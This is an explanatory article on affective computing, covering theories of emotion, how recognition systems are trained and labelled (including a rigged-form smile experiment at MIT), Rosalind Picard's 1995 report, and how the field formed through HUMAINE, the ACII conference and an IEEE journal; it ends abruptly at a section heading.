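# Affective computing from laboratory research to everyday devices

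## What affective computing is and which theories of emotion it uses

Affective computing is the study and design of computer systems that deal with emotion. Some systems estimate what a person feels from a camera image, a voice recording or a sensor on the wrist. Others speak in a cheerful voice, predict how someone will react to bad news, or try to calm an irritated customer. Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), introduced the name in a 1995 technical report called *Affective Computing*. In a book with the same title, Picard (1997) defined the field as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions", and later writers have mostly kept that definition or built on it. Companies that sell such systems tend to call it "emotion AI".

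Affect is a broader term than emotion. An emotion is brief and concerns a particular event, such as anger at a colleague who is late. In *The field of Affective Computing*, Gratch (2021) uses "affect" to cover emotions as well as moods, attitudes and dispositions such as anxiousness, which can last for years. Engineers often use the two words interchangeably, as Picard did.

### The four tasks

The best-known task is recognition, in which a system assigns an emotion label or score to a person from signals such as the face, voice, body or written text. In expression, the machine displays an emotion to the person. Picard's example in 1995 was the Macintosh, which showed a smiling disk when the user inserted one, though it could not perceive emotions. Modelling means writing a program that works out which emotion a situation would produce and how that emotion would change what a person does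 next. Finally, influence means designing a system to change what the user feels or decides. For example, people concede more to an angry negotiator, and Gratch cites experiments in which this held even when a machine expressed the anger.

One product can combine all of these. Picard imagined a computer piano teacher that watches the pupil's face and listens to the playing. It offers harder exercises if the pupil seems interested, and slows down and makes encouraging suggestions if it detects frustration and many mistakes. Detecting the frustration is recognition, using an encouraging tone is expression, and keeping the pupil at the piano is influence. The teacher would also need a model to predict which piece would frustrate the pupil.

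Definitions of affective computing differ slightly in scope. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar, in *Normative Issues of Affective Computing*, use four similar verbs (detect, model, simulate, stimulate) but tie the field to physiological measurement and pattern recognition. A strict reading of their definition excludes a program that predicts a user's frustration just from the fact that the printer has jammed. Researchers have built such programs since the 1990s, so Picard's looser wording fits the field better.

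None of the tasks requires a machine to feel anything. Picard wrote about computers that "have" emotions, but she put "have" in quotation marks. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar point out that, in practice, engineers have copied certain functions of emotions, such as their link to action, without trying to produce the conscious feeling.

### State, experience and expression

A student sits alone in a room, filling in a web form that keeps rejecting the answers. The student is thoroughly frustrated, and smiles.

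In an experiment at MIT, described in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) told 27 graduate students that they were testing how easy a form was to use, but had rigged the form to frustrate them. A large timer ran in the middle of the screen, next to an invented claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished within two minutes. The form rejected the date because of its format, then rejected the "About Me" text for being too short. The students then faced CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, which the researchers had chosen to be nearly impossible to solve. When the students spoke to the camera about what had gone wrong, close to 90% of them smiled, although almost all reported strong frustration.

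Picard's 1995 report distinguishes between emotional state, experience and expression. A person's emotional state is their whole condition while having an emotion, and nobody else can observe it directly. Emotional experience is the part of the state that the person consciously notices. Emotional expression is what the person reveals, on purpose or not. The student's smile is expression, while the irritation the student would admit to is experience. The state includes that irritation and whatever the student has not noticed, perhaps a faster pulse or damp palms. Hoque and colleagues could not determine why the students smiled, but they suggest that it was politeness towards an imagined listener or a way of coping.

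A camera therefore records expression, and any statement about the student's state is an inference. Picard stated that "recognizing emotions" was shorthand for measuring behaviour that has a high probability of accompanying an underlying emotion.

### Four theories of emotion

How risky the inference is depends on what an emotion is, and psychologists disagree about that. Gratch lists the components that most of them accept: an evaluation of what has happened, changes in the body, outward expression, an urge to act, a subjective feeling, and attempts to control the emotion. Much of the disagreement is about how closely these components are linked. Engineers take a position on this, knowingly or not, when they choose what to measure.

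Basic emotion theory, which owes most to the psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that a few emotions are innate and that each has a characteristic, widely shared expression. The usual list is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, though Picard found lists of anything from two to twenty. On this view the components work almost as a single circuit, so a good measurement of one reveals the others. A machine built on the theory would measure facial movement and output the name of an emotion. Ekman and Wallace Friesen's Facial Action Coding System (FACS) supplies the vocabulary, because it describes facial movement as numbered action units. Unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, and a simple rule takes the two together as a sign of delight. For some of the students at the web form, that rule gives the wrong answer. Ekman did allow for such cases: he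 noted that people often smile through unpleasant emotions in company, and described "display rules", the social conventions about what to show. A careful system would then need to know who else is in the room. (The students were alone with a camera.)

The valence and arousal scales describe emotions without naming them. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant and arousal from calm to excited, and every affective state gets a position on both. A machine would output a number for each, estimated from different signals. According to *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026), the sound of a speaker's voice carries most of the information about arousal, while the words carry more of the information about valence. Another common sign of arousal is skin conductance, the skin's electrical conductivity, which rises with sweating. Our smiling student's state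 would be rated unpleasant and fairly excited. A frightened student's state would get the same rating, which is one reason some researchers add a third scale for control or dominance.

In appraisal theory, emotions come from how a person judges an event against their own goals and beliefs. They judge whether it helps or hinders them, whether they expected it, whether they can do anything about it, and who is to blame. Different judgments produce different emotions. A bad event tends to produce fear if it seems beyond control and anger if it seems controllable. A machine built on this theory would measure what the person is trying to do and what has just got in the way. EMA, a program that Gratch built with Stacy Marsella, represents goals and plans explicitly and checks, for example, whether an event threatens a goal. Such a program could predict the student's frustration from a log of error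 messages, without a camera, but it would need to know the student's goals, which are hard to learn outside a laboratory.

The theory of constructed emotion, associated mainly with the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, holds that the brain builds each emotion from context, bodily state and learned concepts. Frustration therefore has no single expression, and one frustrated student may smile at a form while another swears at it. A machine built on this theory would record several signals along with the setting, follow the same person over time, and learn which words that person uses for which states. A universal dictionary of expressions would be of little use to it. Picard had recommended a similar approach for a practical reason. An emotion recogniser needs to find consistent patterns only for one person in a given context, just as a speech recogniser is useful even if it recognises only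 its owner's speech.

### From sensor to score

Calvo and D'Mello (2010) call emotions constructs, meaning quantities that nobody can measure directly, so recognition systems learn from examples instead. The usual procedure is much the same under any of the theories. The smile experiment followed it in these steps.

1. Sensor. A camcorder filmed the students at 30 frames a second, both while they filled in the form and while they watched a funny video of a laughing baby.
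2. Features. Software gave each frame a smile score from 0 to 100. The researchers cut out each smile, from the first movement of the lips to their return to neutral, and divided it into one-second pieces. They then described the pieces with four numbers: the average score, the slope, the peak compared with the peak of the whole smile, and the share of frames above the whole smile's average.
3. Labelled examples. This gave 34 smiles. The 20 from the form got the label "frustrated" and the 14 from the video got "delighted".
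4. Trained classifier. A learning algorithm looked for a rule connecting the numbers to the labels. The best performer was a support vector machine, which searches for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples, in a version that kept the seconds in order. The researchers held back one smile for testing, trained on the others, and repeated this until every smile had been the test case.
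5. Output score. For each new smile the classifier returned one of the two labels, and 92% of its answers were correct.

The slope was the most useful feature. Some students' delighted smiles built up gradually, whereas a frustrated student might start with a big social smile and then drop it. But 34 smiles is a small sample, and Hoque and colleagues warn that their testing method can give optimistic results. Every frustrated smile also came from somebody filling in a form and every delighted one from somebody watching a video, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell those two activities apart.

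Other systems return a probability for each emotion, or a position on the valence and arousal scales. Picard's early proposal was a hidden Markov model, which represents a person as being in one of a few hidden states at any moment, such as interest, joy or distress. The model contains the probability of moving from each state to every other, and the probability of observing a given signal, such as a certain inflection of the voice, in each state. An algorithm works out the most probable sequence of states from a series of observations.

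Today a pretrained neural network usually performs the second step, so nobody has to design the features by hand. El-Tawil and colleagues took WavLM, a network that had already learned general patterns of speech from unlabelled audio, and adjusted its last layers using observers' ratings of podcast speech. They also used large language models to score transcripts without any emotion-labelled training examples, but they still needed labels to check the scores.

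### Three kinds of ground truth

Ground truth is the label that researchers treat as correct. *The Affective Computing Approach to Affect Measurement* (2017) lists three sources for it. Participants can report their own affect, outside observers can report it, or an experiment can elicit it.

Self-report comes closest to measuring what a person experiences. Hoque and colleagues asked their students afterwards to rate their frustration and delight from 1 to 10. Such answers depend on memory and self-image. In the interviews for *Translating Emotions to Annotations* (2025), participants who thought of themselves as emotionally stable responded less to the material, and self-image shaped the ratings regardless of which emotion the researchers were trying to evoke.

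Observer judgement is the more common choice. Hired annotators watch or listen to the recording and label what they perceive. *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025) explains that hiring annotators is easier than collecting self-reports, and that several annotators can rate the same moment, which reduces the effect of any one person's opinion. However, annotators label expressed emotion rather than felt emotion. Gratch found this distinction in the documentation of Amazon's Rekognition software. Amazon advertised that the software could "detect emotions such as happy or sad", while the technical pages referred to emotions that appear to be expressed on the face.

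The third option is to label the recording by the situation, as in the smile experiment. This is easy and consistent, but people do not always react as planned. Three of the 27 students guessed that the form was rigged, and the researchers discarded their frustration clips. For *CAST-Phys* (2025), 61 people watched eighteen videos, two for each of nine target regions on the valence and arousal scales. In one part of the data, the valence ratings split between positive and negative, so the average was neutral.

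So a single recording can have several "correct" labels. Hoque and colleagues showed their 34 clips, without sound, to ten people who knew nothing about the experiment. Only one of the ten labeled one of the frustrated smiles "frustrated". The label for that smile is frustration if it is based on the situation, but delight if it is based on the majority of observers. The paper does not give the student's own rating, but it was probably frustration too, since nearly all the students reported strong frustration. A classifier trained on the observers' labels would have learned to label this smile as delight, and a test against the same labels would have counted that as correct.

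A person's self-report can also differ from the emotion a situation was meant to produce. If an experimenter shows a frightening film to someone who loves horror, the situation label is fear, but the viewer may report enjoyment, and an observer who sees only a still face may write "neutral". Real data show similar, though less clear-cut, gaps. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) had human operators pose as a customer-service chatbot and steer 2,148 written conversations towards a positive, neutral or negative ending. Conversations steered towards a negative ending did end distinctly worse, but those steered towards positive and neutral endings finished with much the same spread of valence. Participants also labelled their first conversation after it ended, and their labels differed notably from those of outside annotators. The two sets of labels matched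 best on neutral messages, gratitude and anger.

El-Tawil and colleagues measured how closely speakers' ratings of their own emotions matched observers' ratings. They used the concordance correlation coefficient, which is twice the covariance of two sets of ratings divided by the sum of their variances and the squared difference between their means. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and is close to 0 when there is none. In a collection of 273 monologues, where speakers rated themselves right after talking, self-reports and averaged observer labels agreed at 0.35 for valence and −0.18 for arousal. In a set of acted conversations, the figures were 0.78 for valence and 0.56 for arousal, but those speakers rated themselves while watching the recordings, roughly as an observer would.

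Whether a system appears to work can depend on whose labels it is tested against. On the monologues, the speech network trained on podcasts scored 0.48 for arousal against observers' labels and 0.03 against the speakers' own. A text network's score for valence fell from 0.64 to 0.31. Observers rated segments of about twelve seconds, while speakers rated whole monologues of about two minutes, but averaging the speech network's predictions over each monologue still left the arousal score low. Valence was easier to predict when the speaker was talking about something that mattered personally. The best language model reached 0.8 against self-reports on the monologues with the highest estimated personal significance. This result also calls for caution, because a language model estimated the significance and the researchers checked only a tenth of its scores by hand.

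## How emotion became an engineering subject

Engineers had instruments for measuring emotion decades before Picard named the field. Manfred Clynes, an inventor and concert pianist, developed one called the sentograph. The subject thinks of an emotion, such as anger, and expresses it by pressing a finger on a button that does not move. The instrument records the force and direction of the press over time. A press for hate might push strongly away from the body, and a press for joy might have a slight bounce.

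Clynes preferred measuring finger pressure to measuring the pulse because, as he noted in his patent *Programmed System For Evoking Emotional Responses*, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating do not correspond one-to-one with particular emotions. He believed that each emotion has a characteristic shape over time, its "essentic form", which the nervous system can express through almost any movement. Feet gave comparable shapes, and so did the chin of a patient paralysed from the neck down. The pressures are small. According to *The Sentograph*, a description of the measuring device, the device can resolve differences of less than 0.05 newtons, about the weight of a small coin.

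In *Generalized Emotion*, Clynes dates the discovery to 1968. He later tested people in many countries, and *The Sentic Experiment*, a later MIT account of his work, credits him with finding a distinct pattern for each emotion that was similar across all his subjects. But as Kirkus Reviews explained when his book *Sentics* appeared in 1976, the subjects generated each state on command. Each recording was therefore labeled with the emotion the subject had been told to produce. The results suggest that people share a gesture for the idea of anger, but someone who is angry without being told to be may press a button quite differently.

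Clynes told Picard that other scientists laughed him off the stage when he first tried to present his ideas about measuring emotion. In April 1994 he received a US patent on a computer version. The patent, *Computerized system for producing sentic cycles and for generating and communicating emotions* (Clynes, 1994), describes a pressure sensor connected to a computer that stores a list of words for emotions. The user goes through a cycle of emotions, expressing each by pressing the sensor with a finger, and the computer records the presses. The machine both stimulated and recorded emotion, a year before anyone used the term "affective computing."

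Affective computing also had forerunners in artificial intelligence. The psychologist Silvan Tomkins, in the essay *Simulation of personality* (edited by Demos, 2010), recalled a fantasy from the late 1930s about a machine in the image of man, which he named the "humanomaton". In 1967 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that a general theory of thinking and problem solving must include the influence of emotion. Picard cited Simon's paper on the first page of her 1997 book and complained that computing still largely ignored emotion thirty years later.

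In Japan, meanwhile, Mitsuo Nagamachi developed Kansei engineering, a method for product design, at Hiroshima University from the 1970s (*kansei* means roughly "feeling" or "sensibility"). People rate products on scales of descriptive words, and statistical analysis connects the ratings to physical features such as shape or colour, so that a designer can aim for a chosen impression. The method deals with how an object makes people feel in general and does not try to detect what one user is feeling at a given moment, which was the problem Picard eventually took up.

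### What changed around 1994

Picard joined the MIT faculty in 1991 and researched ways to search images and video. A user would label a few pictures, and her group's software would learn which visual features went with each label and then find similar pictures. She had not set out to study emotion, and when she read about Clynes in the *Wall Street Journal*, she was amused and filed the article.

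Searching video by image content worked for requests like "find more shots like this", but not for "skip ahead to the interesting part", because nothing in the image determines what is interesting. Picard's example is a shot of a student collecting a diploma. Most viewers would grin at it, but not a mother whose son was killed a week before he would have been at that graduation. A system with data on viewers' reactions could index video by them, and the index could be compact because people use far fewer categories for emotions than for the contents of a picture.

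She had run into a similar gap when designing computer architectures. Nobody knew how to give a machine a sense of what mattered, or of when its priorities should change. Programmers could write rules for cases they had foreseen, but the rules failed when something new came up.

One Christmas Picard read *The Man Who Tasted Shapes* by the neurologist Richard Cytowic, who studied people with synaesthesia, including a man who felt shapes on his palms when he tasted food. Cytowic had expected extra activity in the cortex, the outer part of the brain that researchers associated with perception. He found instead that cortical activity collapsed during these episodes, while activity rose in the limbic system, a group of deeper structures involved in attention, memory and emotion. Picard was interested in attention and memory, and emotion kept coming up in the same literature.

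The neurologist Antonio Damasio's book *Descartes' Error* (1994) gave her the stronger argument. Damasio's patients had damage to the frontal lobes, which communicate closely with the limbic system. They scored normally on intelligence tests and seemed unusually rational, but made disastrous decisions. After losing money on an investment, such a patient might keep investing until all their money was gone. One patient, whom Damasio called Elliot, had frontal damage from a brain tumour. When asked to choose an appointment time, he would go through the possibilities endlessly, apparently without the embarrassment most people would feel at being stared at.

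Damasio proposed that Elliot lacked "somatic markers", the good or bad feelings that experience attaches to options. In a healthy person, a bad feeling rules out many options before any reasoning starts. Without these markers, Elliot had to search through an enormous number of possibilities, and he did not learn from choices that had gone badly. Picard thought the artificial intelligence programs of the time resembled Elliot because they held huge sets of expert rules but had no way to identify which considerations were important.

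The comparison is suggestive, but Elliot's case is evidence about human brains and does not prove that computers need emotions. A program can narrow a search in other ways, such as by giving each option a numerical score, and whether that score counts as an emotion depends partly on how emotion is defined. In her 1997 book, Picard concluded that computers will need "emotions or emotion-like mechanisms" to make good decisions, but that phrase is broad. Most of the applications she proposed in 1995 rest on a more modest idea. If emotion affects what people notice, remember and choose, a computer that works with people would do better if it could detect some of their emotions. This idea does not depend on Damasio being right about somatic markers.

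### Technical Report 321

Picard wrote up the argument over the winter holidays and part of January as a "thought piece" for a few open-minded colleagues. It became Technical Report No. 321 of the Media Laboratory's Perceptual Computing Section. Its definition of affective computing is the same as the one in the 1997 book, but without the word "deliberately". Picard noted in the report that computers, like all media, already influence people's emotions, so the 1995 wording would include a word processor that enrages its user by crashing.

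Rosalind Picard declined to say what emotions are or what causes them. She wanted to give computers the ability to recognise and express affect, and she sorted computers into four kinds: those that could do neither, those that could only recognise it, those that could only express it, and those that could do both.

| Kind | Perceives affect | Expresses affect | Picard's description |
|---|---|---|---|
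| I | No | No | Most computers in 1995, with less ability than a dog |
| II | No | Yes | Natural-sounding voices and expressive on-screen faces; technically the most advanced of the three affective kinds, but in its infancy |
| III | Yes | No | A computer that adjusts to the user's state, for example as a better teacher |
| IV | Yes | Yes | The fullest communication, and perhaps truly "personal" computing |

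The table separates abilities that people tend to treat as one. A computer of the third kind can notice that a pupil is frustrated without showing any emotion itself, and Picard thought this would reassure people who were uneasy about emotional machines. Even a computer of the fourth kind need not act on emotions. She left computers that do so out of the table because they raise ethical questions, which she discussed elsewhere in the report using the example of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

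An obvious objection to computers that perceive emotion was that, as studies had found, different people can show different physiological responses in the same emotional state. Picard again answered that a personal computer only has to learn its owner's responses. She also wanted it to have information about the owner's circumstances. Heart rate goes up on the stairs as well as in a quarrel, so a computer that detects that its owner is climbing stairs will make fewer mistakes. The information might also include that the owner has a lot of money in shares and that the market has just dropped.

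This is a good answer for a device that one person wears for months, but it doesn't help a system that has to judge a stranger from a few seconds of video. It also leaves open where the training examples come from, since the computer must learn when its owner was distressed, and Picard regarded self-reports as highly variable.

An invented example shows how her hidden Markov model would estimate emotion from readings. Suppose the computer piano teacher considers only two states, interest and distress, and both are equally likely at the start. From one reading to the next, the pupil has a 0.8 chance of staying in the same state and 0.2 of switching. The teacher checks the pupil's voice for tension, and the probability of tension is 0.2 when the pupil is interested and 0.7 when the pupil is distressed.

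The voice is tense twice in a row. There are four possible sequences of states. For each sequence, the computer multiplies the probabilities of the starting state, the first tense reading, the move to the next state, and the second tense reading.

| Sequence | Calculation | Result | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress, distress | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.196 | 82% |
| Interest, interest | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.016 | 7% |
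| Interest, distress | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.014 | 6% |
| Distress, interest | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.014 | 6% |

The results add up to 0.24, and dividing each by that total gives the shares (which sum to slightly more than 100% because of rounding). "Distress, distress" is by far the most probable sequence. For long recordings there are far too many sequences to list, so Picard suggested the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable one without checking them all.

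Suppose the third reading is relaxed. The most probable sequence is still distress throughout, at about 45%, followed by distress, distress, interest at about 30%. But the probabilities of all the sequences that end in distress add up to just under 50%, which is the chance that the pupil is distressed now. Because states tend to persist, the model gives less weight to a single reading that does not fit. This is useful when a microphone is noisy, but less useful when the pupil's mood has just improved.

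The example also shows why Picard wanted a separate model for each person. If another pupil's voice is often tense even when the pupil is interested, with a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.2, then after the same two tense readings the probability of "distress, distress" is only 46%, and that of "interest, interest" rises to 34%. A teacher using the first pupil's numbers would be much too confident that the second was distressed. Picard also suggested training different models for different situations, such as being at home, at work or with the boss.

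In its simplest form, the model puts a person in one state at a time, although people can be interested and distressed at once. Picard mentioned extensions that would handle mixtures of emotions, but the report contains no experiment in which a computer used such a model to recognise anyone's emotions. The report was a proposal, supported by other people's early work on faces and synthetic voices and by a long list of imagined applications.

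### From rejection to tenure

Most of what is known about the report's reception comes from Picard herself. In her 2010 memoir, *Affective Computing: From Laughter to IEEE*, she recalls being reluctant to take up the subject. She was approaching her tenure review and had raised over a million dollars for her work on image search. As a woman in engineering, she did not want colleagues to associate her with "emotional", a word she then took to mean irrational. She looked for somebody else to develop the idea, "ideally male and established". In Sigma Xi's *An Interview with Rosalind W. Picard* (2014), she also remembered emotion as a topic that nobody serious wanted to be associated with.

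She submitted a polished version of the report to a journal known for publishing bold ideas. The journal rejected it, and one reviewer thought the content better suited to an in-flight magazine. When she gave a talk to MIT's computer vision researchers, they were unusually silent. Andy Lippman, a normally talkative colleague at the Media Lab, came to her door, jabbed a finger at the document and called it crazy. She asked whether crazy was good at the Media Lab, and he nodded.

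The manuscript was a manifesto with no results of its own, and a journal could reasonably reject it for that reason, though prejudice may also have contributed to the rejection. Picard concedes that the early ideas needed much more work to prove them before they could be published. She had little time to do it, because computer vision papers took years to appear and her tenure case was due within about a year.

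The Media Lab gave Picard ways around the journals. Its founding director, Nicholas Negroponte, liked to compare the lab to the Salon des Refusés, the exhibition of paintings that the official Paris jury had rejected. He invited her to co-write his column in *Wired*, and some readers wrote in to say, "You are at MIT, you can't know anything about emotion." The lab also had money from a consortium of companies "with no strings attached", so she did not need to persuade a grant panel first. Picard believes her group would never have got started without that money.

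The pattern-recognition researcher Peter Hart also encouraged Rosalind Picard, telling her to drop image search altogether. In July 1995 he hosted her first presentation of the ideas outside MIT, and the next month she renamed her research group "Affective Computing". The lab's director approved, remarking that people would confuse "affective" with "effective".

Rosalind Picard signed a book contract in 1996, gave birth to her first son, and finished *Affective Computing* nine months later. A fresh copy went into her tenure file. She had no peer-reviewed journal articles on the subject, only conference papers on analysing affective signals, and her other articles were about mathematical models for image search. Some reviewers wondered if two different people had written the book and the papers. Her tenure case still went through, in the director's words, "like a hot knife through butter".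 According to her Wikipedia biography, she received tenure in 1998.

Specialist venues took longer to accept the work. A computer vision conference rejected her first paper on recognising emotion from physiological signals because it had no computer vision in it. She then began putting phrases like "signal processing" and "machine intelligence" in her titles, and reviewers stopped complaining that the work did not fit. One journal editor still made her satisfy five reviewers instead of the usual three.

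### Setting Picard's account beside the historians'

Picard's memoir is a lively source, but it is one person's recollection fifteen years later, and she says in it that she is not a historian. It contains at least one error, since she quotes her 1995 definition with the word "deliberately", which the 1995 report does not contain. She also gives no reference for her statement that other researchers replicated Clynes's measurements.

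Historians mostly start the story earlier. Wilson (2009), in *Would I Had Him with Me Always*, finds emotion in artificial intelligence from the 1940s onwards. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a famous journal paper that described nerve cells in the language of logic. The next article in the same issue, by Pitts and Jerome Lettvin, was a mathematical theory of "affective psychoses". Pitts and Lettvin used two variables, level of feeling and level of activity, to try to describe severe mental illness, including what doctors now call bipolar disorder.

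The paper may have been a joke. Lettvin said decades later that colleagues had accused him and his coauthor of a homosexual affair because they spent so much time together, and that the paper was their revenge, a way to "explain" that they had been busy with brilliant science. Even so, a journal printed equations for emotion half a century before Picard's report. Much of Wilson's essay is about the affection between the men who founded the field, which she argues was one of the ways the research got done. Her argument concerns the researchers' feelings and doesn't show that their machines were affective.

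Like Picard, Wilson describes emotions becoming a respectable scientific topic again in the mid-1990s, "after decades of neglect", and connects the change to work in neuroscience and psychology such as Damasio's.

Nagy (2022), in *Watching feeling*, traces a more continuous history, from arguments about cybernetic models of emotion at post-war conferences, through early uses of computers in state mental hospitals, to the Media Lab. In this account, emotion was a technical object long before any algorithm recognised it. *Techniques of the Affect Lab*, the introduction to Grant Bollmer's 2023 book *The Affect Lab*, adds asylums, prisons and parlours where people used instruments to detect emotion inside a body. Clynes's pressure button fits the history of these instruments at least as well as it fits the history of computing.

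The historians also examine how the tools affected the idea of emotion. *Labels and Emotions* describes machine-learning techniques as mediating between scientific concepts, such as a list of basic emotions, and data about how people express them. In Report 321, for example, Picard acknowledged that psychologists disagreed about whether basic emotions exist, but she adopted a small set of categories (or a few scales) anyway because this simplified recognition. That was a sensible choice for an engineer, but it meant that her hidden Markov model could recognize only the states somebody had put into it.

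The sharpest disagreement is over who benefited. Picard's memoir opens with Jodie, a young autistic woman whose wristband showed her skin conductance falling while she paced before a talk. A friend had told her to stop pacing, and when he saw the data he promised not to tell her that again. Picard presents this as an example of what the technology can do for people. Nagy (2022), in *Autism and the Making of Emotion AI*, argues that developers of facial emotion recognition have repeatedly used autism for their own purposes, as an appealing use case, a source of ideas about how to make emotion computable, and a testbed. Jodie's wristband was a different technology, and by Picard's account it helped her. It was also a product of Affectiva, which Picard had co-founded and chaired, as she discloses at the end of the memoir.

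## The research communities and how they joined into a field

When Picard renamed her group in 1995, people in several disciplines were already working on emotion and machines. They went to different conferences and did not all mean the same thing by "emotion". Ma and Yarosh, in *A Review of Affective Computing Research Based on Function-Component-Representation Framework*, note that researchers rarely discuss the theory behind affective computing. One likely reason is that each group already had its own working definition and test of success, and saw little need to question either.

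### What each group was looking for

Signal-processing researchers, including Picard, treated emotion as a measurable change in the body, such as in skin conductance, heart activity or pupil width. They succeeded if a program could sort new recordings into the correct states, which is easier if the states are repeatable. *Piecing Together the Emotion Jigsaw* (Cowie and Schröder, 2005) reports that one of Picard's subjects developed mental routines for entering particular states on demand. Picard also wanted wearable sensors that could measure emotion as it occurred in daily life. When she described this to the Harvard psychologist Jerome Kagan, he told her she was "shooting for the moon."

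Computer vision researchers treated emotion as something visible on a face, and a program succeeded if it labeled images as human viewers did. Researchers could therefore succeed without finding out what the person in the picture felt. Speech researchers looked for emotion in how people say things. Cowie and Schröder describe the usual procedure, which is to extract curves for pitch and loudness, split them at the pauses, describe each piece (for example, whether the loudness builds over the phrase), and relate the descriptions to an emotion. Telephone companies were interested in this work, so success often meant detecting an annoyed caller.

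The cognitive modellers worked from appraisal theory and did not need to detect anyone's emotions. Gratch and Marsella developed EMA for the Mission Rehearsal Exercise, a training simulation for soldiers at the University of Southern California. Gratch (2025) explains in *Twenty-Five Years of Research in Affective Computing* that a film's writers can script its characters' emotions in advance, but a virtual human in a simulation has to react sensibly to whatever the trainee does. EMA also had to reproduce irrational aspects of emotion, such as wishful thinking. The modellers were satisfied if a character reacted as a person might.

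Psychologists wanted to explain emotion, and they used the machines partly as laboratory equipment. An experimenter can make a virtual opponent smile exactly the same way at every participant, which no human actor can do. Gratch's student Celso de Melo used virtual players to study what people infer from an expression. If an opponent exploits you in a game and then looks guilty, you may conclude that it was an accident and give them another chance, but if they smile, you expect them to do it again.

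Researchers in human-computer interaction judged a system by its effect on the user. Kristina Höök's term "affective loop" describes a system that responds to the user's actions in a way that affects them emotionally and draws them into doing more. Cowie and Schröder point out that a drum does this too, without any information about the drummer's feelings. Some researchers in this group later objected to treating emotion as information for a machine to extract. The community was slow to accept the subject. The Association for Computing Machinery rejected Picard's first paper, saying it fitted none of the subjects the field covered.

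Humanities scholars study the engineers and their assumptions. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar ask what engineers mean by "affect" or "emotion", and whether the technology represents it adequately. They are more interested in clarifying the premises of the debate than in winning it. In *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West*, White and Katsuno (2022) compare affective computing, which they describe as a North Atlantic field, with Japanese kansei engineering. They argue that designers build their own culture's assumptions about emotion into software.

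The groups could not simply pool their results. "Anger" in a vision dataset might mean lowered brows and tight lips, while in EMA it meant a blocked goal and somebody to blame. Anyone combining the two in one system would need a reason to treat them as the same thing.

### HUMAINE

The groups first met at small workshops. Picard says she did little to organise the workshops and credits about a dozen others, including the psychologist Klaus Scherer and the computer scientists Ana Paiva, Jianhua Tao and Tieniu Tan. She often spoke at them, as did the philosopher Aaron Sloman and the cognitive scientist Andrew Ortony.

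The European Union then paid for something much larger. HUMAINE, the Human-Machine Interaction Network on Emotion, ran from January 2004 to December 2007 under the psychologist Roddy Cowie at Queen's University Belfast. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists 28 other participants. They came from eleven countries and included France Telecom as well as universities. The project description admits that the ideas behind emotion-oriented systems were not advanced enough for anyone to be sure of their potential. HUMAINE divided the work into six areas:

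- theory of emotion
- signals and signs
- the structure of emotional interactions
- emotion in cognition and action
- emotion in communication and persuasion
- usability

The areas deliberately cut across the old disciplines. The teams in each area would hold a workshop and build an "exemplar", a piece of work meant to show others how to proceed.

Cowie and Marc Schröder, a speech technologist, set out the reasoning in their 2005 paper, though they present it as their own view and not HUMAINE's. They argued that progress had been limited because each group was working on a fragment. They also thought researchers had concentrated on the wrong kind of emotion. "Episodic" emotions, such as a burst of rage, are brief and fairly rare. "Pervasive" emotion is the mild positive or negative feeling that colours people's experience nearly all the time, and a computer that talks with people would deal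 mostly with that. People who recorded everyday behaviour kept finding that it did not look like a series of anger and happiness episodes, but colleagues often responded that the data must be poor.

Cowie and Schröder also asked whose view of an emotion a system should match. A lie detector should establish whether the person is really lying. A machine that makes ordinary conversation only needs to detect what a typical observer would notice, and they thought it should be fooled about as often as a person would be. A careers adviser or a teacher may need to reach the same conclusion as the person concerned. So the right label depends on what the system is for. This would have been a good basis for a common field, but every group would have had to give up the idea that its own measurements came closest to the truth.

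The groups did agree on a file format. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, set up a group on the subject in 2006 and published Emotion Markup Language 1.0 in May 2014. A program can use it to record that a person showed happiness between the third and ninth seconds of a video, how intense the happiness was, and the level of confidence in that label. The standard lets users choose the list of emotions because there was no consensus on which to include or what to name them.

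### A conference, a journal and a handbook

The International Conference on Affective Computing and Intelligent Interaction (ACII) first met in Beijing on 22–24 October 2005. In the proceedings, *Affective Computing and Intelligent Interaction*, Tao, Tan and Picard report that they selected 45 talks and 82 posters from 205 submissions. About 140 people from 32 countries attended. Tao and Tan worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so the field's main conference began in China, while HUMAINE was still under way in Europe. The second ACII took place in Lisbon in 2007. On her website, Ana Paiva credits HUMAINE with turning ACII into an established conference.

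HUMAINE's funding was temporary, so to continue, its members founded a worldwide professional body, the HUMAINE Association, in June 2007. By November it had chosen an American, Gratch, as president-elect, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *ICT Researcher Named to Leadership Post* (2007). It later became the Association for the Advancement of Affective Computing (AAAC), which still runs the ACII conference. AAAC's *Conferences* page lists the twelfth ACII in Glasgow in 2024 and the next in Canberra in 2025, the first in Australia.

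*IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing* published its first issue in 2010. Paiva describes it as a result of HUMAINE, while Gratch, its first editor-in-chief, writes that he founded it. Both accounts can be true, since by then Gratch was a leading figure in HUMAINE's successor. Picard had disguised her subject in her titles, but researchers could publish in the new journal without doing so. By 2021 its impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, was 7.17, which Gratch ranked among the highest in computer science.

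The *Oxford Handbook of Affective Computing*, edited by Rafael Calvo, Sidney D'Mello, Gratch and the psychologist Arvid Kappas, appeared in 2014. Its editors called the field "blossoming" and wrote that it was "about to turn 18". The book covered both engineering and the psychology of emotion, with chapters on uses such as learning, games and health care. Newcomers could now learn the subject from one volume, although it did not offer a single theory of emotion.

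### Whether Europe moved ahead

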